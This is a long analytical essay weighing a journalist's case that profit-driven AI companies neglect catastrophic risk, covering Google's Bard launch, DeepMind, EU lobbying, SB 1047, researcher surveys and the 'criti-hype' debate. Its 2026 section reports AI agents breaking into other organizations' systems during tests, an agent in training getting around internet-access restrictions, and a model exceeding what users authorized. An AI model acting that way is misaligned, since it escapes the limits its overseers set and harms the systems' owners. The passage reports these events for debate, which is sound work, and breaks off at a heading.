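Google released Bard, its first public chatbot, in March 2023. Lovely writes that the company panicked over a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology, declared a "code red", and rushed Bard out over staff opposition. His source is a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

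The investigation supports Lovely on the main point. Staff who tried Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team had said Bard wasn't ready. Lovely leaves out Gennai's reply that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited experiment with disclaimers. He also doesn't mention the employees who thought Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. His order of events is slightly wrong, since Google declared the code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared but before the new Bing did.

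This is still the best of his cases, because it shows how Google behaved before and after a rival released a chatbot. Google had done much of the research behind chatbots, and employees told Bloomberg that it had been cautious about putting one into its main products. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive faults in anything they called an "experiment". Gennai told the ethics reviewers that products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough for a launch. The company and its technology were much the same as before, and the main change was that a rival had moved first.

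Competition doesn't explain everything in the report. Google pushed out Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". That looks like a large organization's ordinary dislike of internal critics. Some employees also sincerely believed that early release improves a product because users find the faults.

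Nobody at Google thought Bard might escape human control, so the episode bears on extinction only indirectly. It shows managers under pressure lowering their standard for fairness while keeping their standard for child safety. The Bard case can't settle whether a company in a hurry would treat a test for catastrophic risk the way Google treated child safety or the way it treated fairness, which is what matters for Lovely's larger argument.

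### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. Lovely cites a *New York Times* report that DeepMind's founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed. He adds that DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included Larry Page and the existential risk researcher Toby Ord, met in 2015 and never met again.

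The Oxford Martin School quotes Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, who believed that Google's offer wasn't the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn said he did not know the details. DeepMind's talks with Google over independence went on until 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, told staff that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

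If Tallinn is right, the founders took less money in exchange for outside oversight and ended up with oversight by the buyer. Profit is one explanation for Google's refusal to let DeepMind go, but almost any owner that had paid for a valuable laboratory would refuse, and a defense ministry would probably refuse sooner than Google did. The case is better evidence about ownership than about the market. DeepMind also had a second ethics board, for its work with British public hospitals. That board first met in June 2016 and included outsiders such as the editor of *The Lancet*, so the company could accept outside scrutiny in at least one part of its work.

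The dispute over control hasn't ended. After a 2026 reshuffle that involved a chairman's role for Hassabis, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described employees who wondered whether he would keep any real influence and whether Google was moving power from London to its California headquarters. They were speculating, but the founders had wanted an arrangement that would leave no doubt about such questions.

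### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

In May 2023 Altman urged the United States Congress to regulate AI. Lovely contrasts this with the companies' conduct while the European Union was writing its AI Act. Microsoft lobbied to keep foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, out of the law. Altman threatened to leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome, then quickly withdrew the threat.

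Company documents support this case better than the others. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. In the paper, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, were not "high risk" in themselves. That label would have brought strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass as human work.

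The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision. It had a shorter list of duties for foundation models, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, and OpenAI told *Time* that it supported treating these models as a separate category. As Lovely says, Microsoft failed to get foundation models excluded from the Act.

The best explanation for this is that the companies want to avoid costs. Google and Microsoft argued that the heaviest duties should fall on the firms that use a model for a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the firms that build the models. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, complained that OpenAI asks politicians for regulation but refuses when someone offers to make its own safety practices a legal minimum.

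There was also an honest case for OpenAI's position. GPT-3 was not very dangerous in 2022, and many people outside AI companies would rather regulate uses than models. OpenAI also asked to be able to make safety updates quickly, without waiting for an official assessment. The documents show what the company wanted, but legislators may have had their own reasons for agreeing. Much of the argument was over uses such as drafting exam questions and job descriptions. The episode weakens OpenAI's claim to welcome regulation, but it reveals little about how the company would treat a lethal danger.

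### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to humanity, not to investors. It fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back within five days, after Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff and most threatened to accept. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Lovely takes this as proof that financial interests prevail, and the firing had disrupted a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. But he also reports that the directors acted because they mistrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. The episode shows that investors and staff could defeat the board, but not whether they would have done so if the board had acted over a specific danger.

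### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophe. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could have been held liable if such a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and the developer's safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

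Lovely covered the fight over California's AI safety bill more closely than any of the others. His *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (August 2024) argued that AI's leaders want regulation only until someone tries to regulate them. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) carried his explanation that the industry mainly did not want to be liable for harm, but made other arguments because it could not say so.

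In an October op-ed for The Guardian, Lovely described the opposition to the bill. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists close to Newsom. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the bill in print and, he says, did not disclose that the same firm backed her start-up. Eight Democrats in Congress asked for a veto, and the first three signatories had taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. Nancy Pelosi, whose husband held between $16 million and $80 million in the stocks and options of four technology companies, then publicly opposed the bill too. Her spokesperson told Lovely that she owns no stocks and has no part in her husband's trades.

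Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, doesn't believe him, because a broader bill would have been even less likely to get his signature. Mowshowitz suggests that Newsom was moved by fear for the state's industry, lobbying, thoughts of a presidential campaign, or some mixture of these. The first motive is not corrupt. Newsom boasts in his message that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and any governor would worry about them.

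Lovely also mentions a more personal motive for Pelosi. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, was likely to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter. That was speculation, but if it was true, family ambition explains part of what Lovely attributes to money.

The evidence supports his criticism of the industry's arguments. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed which developers the bill covered and how far its "kill switch" requirement reached. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google, in long letters to lawmakers, had said little about the whistleblower protections, while opponents attacked the testing rules. According to the blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, OpenAI's only stated criticism was that Congress, not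 a state, should handle the matter, but no comparable federal law was in prospect.

He is less careful about how united the companies were. His post *The tech industry is the biggest blocker to meaningful AI* described "fierce and nearly uniform opposition" from the industry. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the industry was divided, with Google, Meta and OpenAI against the bill and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favor. If profit alone decided where companies stood, Anthropic and Musk, who has his own AI company, should have opposed the bill too, unless they expected it to hurt their rivals more.

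Lovely also uses opinion polls to argue that Newsom defied the public. In one national poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, and 62 percent of Californians supported it even when an opponent of the bill had helped write the poll's arguments against it. Lovely acknowledges that groups sympathetic to the bill commissioned or ran all these polls. Most people had probably never heard of the bill before a pollster described it to them, so I would give more weight to the legislature's vote, in which about two-thirds of each chamber supported it.

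The fight over SB 1047 is informative because the bill dealt with liability. As Lovely points out, a licensing system might protect big companies from small competitors, but no firm wants to pay for more of the damage it causes. The bill would have made developers bear some of the cost of a disaster, and most developers with a public position opposed it, as a theory of externalities predicts. However, the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage is very far below extinction. A company could oppose the bill while thinking extinction impossible, or while fearing it and believing the bill useless.

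The next California bill required less. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes SB 53, which would make a handful of large developers publish their safety policies and follow them. Most of them were already publishing similar policies. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Industry's objections changed to fit the new text, which may mean that some of the earlier ones were pretexts, though a new bill naturally attracts new complaints.

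### The comparison with ExxonMobil

Lovely compares the AI companies to ExxonMobil and writes that the company had "discovered conclusively" by 1977 that its product caused global warming. "Conclusively" is too strong, because researchers had not yet settled the question. But Exxon did receive a serious warning that year, when one of its scientists, James Black, told managers that scientists generally regarded burning fossil fuels as the most likely way for people to be changing the climate.

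Exxon is notorious because it kept quiet about its own scientists' climate findings and cast doubt on them, and the public had to wait decades for its internal papers. The heads of the leading AI laboratories, by contrast, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. More than 110 current and former staff of the top five AI companies endorsed SB 1047, and Links reports that about 1,400 engineers at major AI companies later signed a petition for ways to regulate the pace of development.

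The change in Altman's language may be a closer resemblance. In January 2023 he described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". In May, when senators asked him a similar question under oath, he did not mention extinction. In November he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that things were going to be great. Lovely connects the change to OpenAI getting closer to profitability. Altman might also have changed his mind or chosen his words for the audience, and three remarks in a year aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

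The oil industry's record also cannot show that the danger from AI is real. Exxon's scientists relied on measurements and well-understood physics, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether AI could do what Lovely fears.

### The changed policies and pauses of 2026

For two years after the cover story, the companies showed little sign of restraint. In 2026 their record became more mixed.

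Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models grow more powerful. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The laboratory with perhaps the strongest reputation for caution had adopted the race argument as policy. Competition had changed what the company was willing to promise, though greed need not be the reason. Someone who cared only about safety could also conclude that a lone pause achieves little while rivals carry on, and Gan's model gives some support to that view.

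Over the summer, OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios covered the decision in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

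OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters explained in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorized.

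On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Links reports that within hours Altman agreed, Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Hassabis expressed support, and it emerged that the companies had been in talks for weeks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model.

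These events show that competing companies can sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch while its rivals were releasing new models. This restraint doesn't refute the argument from externalities, which implies only that a company will take too little care.

The August pauses are compatible with that. Breaking into another company exposes the developer to lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers, so self-interest alone would be reason to halt. The pauses were also brief and covered only some kinds of work. Even the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market was one that paying customers would have noticed and disliked.

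The September pause is harder to reconcile with Lovely's view of how these companies behave. It was broad, and OpenAI said it would end when a condition was met, not on a set date. If it lasts for months while competitors move ahead, it will be real evidence against that view. Socialist writers should say in advance that they would count it as such, because a theory that treats every release as proof of recklessness and every pause as forced can't be proved wrong and so explains nothing.

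The call for common rules fits the race argument better, but it also suits the companies that make it. A shared limit on the pace of development keeps companies in their current order, which is attractive to Anthropic and OpenAI at the front and much less so to Meta, which is trying to catch up. Zuckerberg's refusal is therefore unsurprising. But his own example counts against the race argument, since Meta delayed a model without any common rule.

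Links predicts that the companies' measures will remain mostly formal and serve to absorb public anxiety. That may be right, but in October 2026 it was too early to know. The same article reports that Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and that his vice president, JD Vance, called them a "Trojan horse". In that month at least, some of the companies were asking for more restraint than the American government wanted to impose.

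### Limits of the case reports

Lovely chose his episodes to support an argument. Cases of restraint are also harder to find, because a company's decision to quietly drop a dangerous product is unlikely to leak. The Bloomberg report incidentally includes one case that Lovely leaves out, in which Google kept its chatbot technology out of its main products for years.

There is also no public or nonprofit laboratory working on equally powerful systems that could be compared with the companies to learn what profit adds. Of the obvious candidates, DeepMind sold itself and OpenAI took on investors. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is Google before and after ChatGPT, but it shows the effect of competition, not profit, because Google sought profit throughout. Weaker evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic did similar things after similar incidents despite their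 quite different reputations. This suggests that their situation mattered more than their character.

Many of the sources are anonymous. An unnamed Google researcher told Lovely that big companies treat safety as "a kind of silly distraction", and most of the 18 workers who spoke to Bloomberg were also unnamed. These sources may well be right, but employees who are content with their company have less reason to contact a reporter. The EU lobbying papers and Newsom's veto message are better evidence because anyone can read them, but they concern regulation, where the charge that companies protect their profits was already easiest to believe.

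## Expert warnings, and the charge that they are a sales pitch

A company's record can show that it would handle a deadly technology carelessly, but not that the technology is deadly. Lovely and Phillips are journalists, and they rely on people who build and study AI for evidence of the danger itself. Many readers on the left distrust those people most of all, because saying that a product could end the world is also a way to boast about its power.

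### The surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Lovely cites its 2022 survey, in which nearly half of the machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for all of humanity. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked how likely AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this wording gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. AI Impacts also tried other wordings, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

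AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same general question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

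The median doubled between the two editions, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half say 10 or more, a few changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10. The figures also cover outcomes in which humans survive but have no power.

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and self-selection can greatly affect results. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. An emailed survey about AI progress in general should attract a less skewed group than an event about extinction, but nobody knows by how much.

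The answers also depend on how AI Impacts words its questions. Researchers in the latest edition gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. People who are this unsure about when machines will be able to do all human work are unlikely to have precise views on whether those machines will kill everyone. Bengio told Lovely that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent. If he is roughly right, many of the researchers who answered 10 percent had not thought much about the risk.

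According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening human survival. IDM adds that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent.

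These surveys can't measure the danger, but they do show that serious concern is common among AI researchers. The latest edition says it probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew on. So most of the answers came from people with less to gain from selling those companies' products.

### The 2023 signatories and the 2026 warnings

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction on May 30, 2023. Lovely counts nearly 700 signatories, most of them academics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, signed at the top. LeCun, who was then in charge of AI research at Meta, did not think the danger was real. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent, Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent, so LeCun's is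 lower than the others by a factor of at least a thousand. Some people on the paper's list mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of power, but that can't account for so large a gap.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

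Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The next day Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable" (Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

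Coxon had worked at two of the leading laboratories, so his account is good evidence of what people there believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because experience of pretraining models does not give anyone a way to measure the chance that a future system will escape control. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would, and that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking where they came from.

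### Is a 5 percent chance enough to worry about?

Lovely answers this kind of uncertainty with Chalmers's remark that a 5 percent chance is enough to worry about. Chalmers was talking about the chance that human-level AI arrives, but readers could easily think he meant the chance of extinction. A 5 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by the about 8 billion people alive, gives 400 million expected deaths. If human-level AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving and then a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.5 percent and the expected toll is 40 million, which is still far too many to ignore.

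An accelerationist can reply that the same arithmetic favors AI. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI would save 10 million lives a year by curing diseases. If delaying it by a year for extra safety work cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, the delay would save an expected 80 million lives and would clearly be the better choice. If the delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 8 million lives, fewer than the 10 million lost by waiting, and the accelerationist would be right to oppose it.

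The chance that human-level AI arrives doesn't affect this comparison. If it is 5 percent, both sides shrink to a twentieth, and delay still comes out ahead in the first case, by 4 million lives to half a million. So Chalmers is right that doubt about whether such machines will ever exist is a poor reason to ignore them. But a person can accept his argument and still oppose every proposed restriction, if they think extra time would hardly make the machines safer. Lovely also counts the people who would never be born, which gives him a further reason to favor delay.

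A different objection is that the starting number is worthless. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental alarm say that people should examine the particular routes to disaster and the assumptions behind figures that look precise. This is good advice, and it applies to low estimates too, since someone who says the risk is too small to bother with has also made an estimate, even without writing down a number. But it also means that a skeptic who can't see any plausible route to extinction has no duty to start from 5 percent just because surveyed researchers did.

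The arithmetic also makes very small probabilities look too important. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 percent gives 800,000 expected deaths, and so would an imaginary apocalypse given the same probability. Nobody could act on every risk that small. But governments ordinarily do act on risks of 5 or 10 percent. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it. Those frameworks usually deal with hazards that engineers can measure, though, and nobody has measured this one.

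### The criti-hype objection

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic believes the seller's claims about what a machine can do but says the results will be terrible, so the audience still comes away impressed by it.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", a line that Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes, and they regard existential risk as part of the fraud. Their argument rests on Bender's description of a language model as a stochastic parrot, a program that stitches together likely sequences of words without understanding them. On this view, there is nothing to fear from such a program, so predictions of doom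 can only be advertising or delusion. Transformer replies that Bender thinks training on text alone cannot "in principle" teach a system meaning, so no improvement in the systems' performance could change her mind. Whether a machine can break into a bank is also a separate question from whether it understands the bank's software.

Lovely quotes a more political version of the charge from Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. She calls stories about existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room", so that nothing meaningful changes in the present. On this view, companies like to talk about a distant disaster because it delays rules on what they are doing now. Lovely is somewhat surprised that LeCun and Andrew Ng claim to agree with her, since neither is a critic of big technology companies. He describes Ng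 as the chief scientist for AI at the Chinese company Baidu at the time.

Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, makes the strongest version of the objection. When the September warnings appeared, he wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. His September 16 article in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), is more careful. He says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and notes that technologists have said such things for years. But he asks why people who see a 10 percent chance of extinction keep building the technology, and answers that "the risk is the justification."

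Seymour reasons that if AI will be immensely powerful and dangerous, careful people must build it before careless people do. OpenAI's founders used this argument in 2015, when they set out to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The fear that should stop a company from building AI then becomes its reason to build faster. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the article, adds that Seymour thinks scientific boasting works the same way. He says that OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but that the agents had built on the work of two mathematicians and the result had not been scientifically reviewed.

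Expert warnings can work as a sales pitch even if nobody is lying. People who fear AI but think they should build it first will found or join AI companies, while those who think nobody should build it will stay away. Investors will give money to those who promise the most powerful machine, and a sincere belief in its danger makes that promise more convincing. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* accepts that there are plenty of true believers, but argues that their view has become standard in the industry partly because it suits the companies. It also says that the more people talk about what a future machine might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now.

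Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* points out that few of these insiders ask the world to stop. According to the piece, they want people to accept AI as inevitable and ask how it should be built instead of whether it should be. In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

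Past warnings also make people suspicious. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was too dangerous to release. When OpenAI did release it, the only result was more curiosity about the company. The article, published before the September warnings, says that AI executives had already largely moved on from extinction to warnings about jobs and cyberattacks. It suggests that Anthropic's alarm about the hacking skills of its Mythos model helped prepare for a public sale of shares.

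### The replies from Lovely and Phillips

Lovely answers the sales-pitch charge mainly by pointing to who signed the 2023 statement and who didn't. The only signatory who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, who heads an office software maker and funds much of the AI safety movement. Nobody from Amazon, Apple, IBM or a leading AI chip maker signed, and neither did any Meta executive. Lovely asks why the heads of the big technology firms would not sign the statement if it was meant to advertise their products.

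This is a good reply to anyone who thinks big technology companies planned the extinction story together, but a weaker one to Seymour. The company heads who did sign ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were raising money on the promise of AGI and so had the most to gain if people believed in its power. IBM and Apple were selling other products. The academics who made up most of the list are harder for Seymour to explain, though some of them had grants from the same safety funders.

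Lovely's observation about Meta is also now dated. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and said the industry would probably have to leave its "default path". Lovely's supporters can say the evidence has become too strong for even Meta to ignore, while Seymour's can say Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals and had learned to talk as they do.

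Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy told Lovely that she wished people didn't associate concern about extinction with the industry, because it is "a very anti-industry belief to have". If the companies are building something that will kill everyone, she said, the law should restrict them very stringently. Newport's Ford comparison supports her argument. If Ford said that its trucks might explode, regulators would take them off the road and ask to see the test results, and nobody would conclude that the trucks were safe and Ford was showing off.

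Phillips argues that a false alarm doesn't rule out a real danger. He also names people who warn about AI without working for an AI company, including Bailey of the Bank of England, the British government's AI Security Institute and dozens of researchers who he says have no financial stake. These examples answer the claim that all alarm about AI comes from the industry. But Bailey was talking about banks, and the institute works on cyberattacks as well as the larger dangers, so neither example shows that an independent body expects extinction. The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence, because researchers were asked about extinction and most people in the field work outside the leading companies. Vinsel's critics could still reply that academics hear the hype too.

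The philosopher Émile Torres doubted the signatories' motives in another way. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (June 2023), Torres argued that leading figures in AI who talk about extinction are "not really concerned with the fate of actual humans". Torres may be right about some of them, but people with bad motives can still warn about a real danger.

### Lobbying, investment and resignations

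If expert warnings are a sales pitch, AI companies and their staff should behave differently than if companies find the warnings unwelcome. Lobbying distinguishes the two views less clearly than Lovely suggests, though. He finds it telling that OpenAI tried to soften European rules while Altman was asking Congress for regulation, and he quotes Altman saying in November 2023 that "current models are fine" and needed no heavy regulation. That position is strange if Altman believed his own warnings, but a company that profits from vague talk of danger would also oppose rules that cost it money. The lobbying mostly shows that companies dislike regulation, which both sides already believed.

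The laws proposed after the warnings are clearer evidence against Myers West. If companies talk about extinction to prevent action now, it has worked badly, because fear of catastrophe led to SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and then to the plan by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence. Public opinion has also turned out badly for them. In a mid-September 2026 poll of 2,100 American adults for Politico, summarized by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 48 percent wanted a pause in developing advanced AI and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Myers West could answer that the strictest proposals are also the least likely to pass, and that they draw attention away from weaker but achievable rules. Inioluwa Deborah Raji offered Lovely a milder version of Myers West's idea, which he found much more plausible. She suggested that if the technology giants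 have to be the bad guy, they would rather it be over something abstract and far away.

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the warnings are terrible marketing, though the money that has poured into AI throughout the years of warnings seems at first to favor the skeptics. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman offering a microwave that will paralyze the buyer's family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race, the odds that Altman and Amodei have given for AI.

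Smith is probably right about customers and voters but not about investors. Refusing to buy shares in an AI company makes an investor no safer from extinction, so the risk gives them no reason to stay out. But the claim that the company may soon own a machine able to do almost any job makes its shares more attractive. Serazio (2026) similarly says in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise a technology's extraordinary power.

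Altman's plans for OpenAI's shares don't fit this explanation well. Kommersant reports that in September 2026 he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of questions about safety. If fear makes investors want shares, OpenAI should have wanted to sell when alarm was at its height. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown might give some companies more time to raise their profits before a sale. That is possible, but a theory that explains both selling during a panic and waiting for it to pass doesn't predict much. Altman may also have had financial reasons to wait that he didn't disclose.

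People who leave the companies provide a better test. If the warnings were only public relations, employees would have no reason to keep repeating them after leaving. Hinton became more outspoken after he left Google. Coxon accused both of his former employers of irresponsibility, which is unlikely to help them sell their products. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up money by leaving. These cases don't show how common such views are, because employees who leave without worries seldom say so publicly.

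Defector is right that most of the worried insiders stay, but that doesn't show they are lying. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that outsiders see only two explanations for executives who warn of doom and build the technology anyway, that they are psychopaths or that they don't believe their own warnings. Smith offers two others, that they expect someone else to build it if they don't, and that they hope it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. An employee with a high salary has a strong motive to find the first of Smith's explanations, the race argument, convincing, and he can sincerely believe it even if it is wrong.

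### Sincere, profitable and true

A warning can be both sincere and good for business, and neither fact settles whether it is true. If the person giving a warning benefits from it, listeners should give it less weight, but they should not treat it as evidence of the opposite. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. If insiders would be just as likely to sound the alarm whether or not it was real, their alarm is not evidence either way, and the reader's estimate should stay at 5 percent.

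If insiders would warn of the danger 90 percent of the time when it was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the estimated probability of the danger to about 7 percent. The estimate should fall only if insiders were more likely to warn about an imaginary danger than a real one, and neither Seymour nor Bender and Hanna give a reason to think they are. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning holds for any others. Criti-hype can make an insider's warning worthless as evidence, and it may have done so for many of Altman's. To show that the danger is not real, Seymour needs his other argument, that a language model has no goals of its own.

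## Tests and incidents, and whether AI systems have goals

Seymour also argues that a language model has no goals of its own, so nothing in it could want to escape or do harm. When Lovely wrote his cover story, people who feared extinction could answer this with little more than anecdotes. By the autumn of 2026 they could point to an attack on a company by hundreds of AI agents, and to two long reports on how it happened.

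### The evidence in 2024

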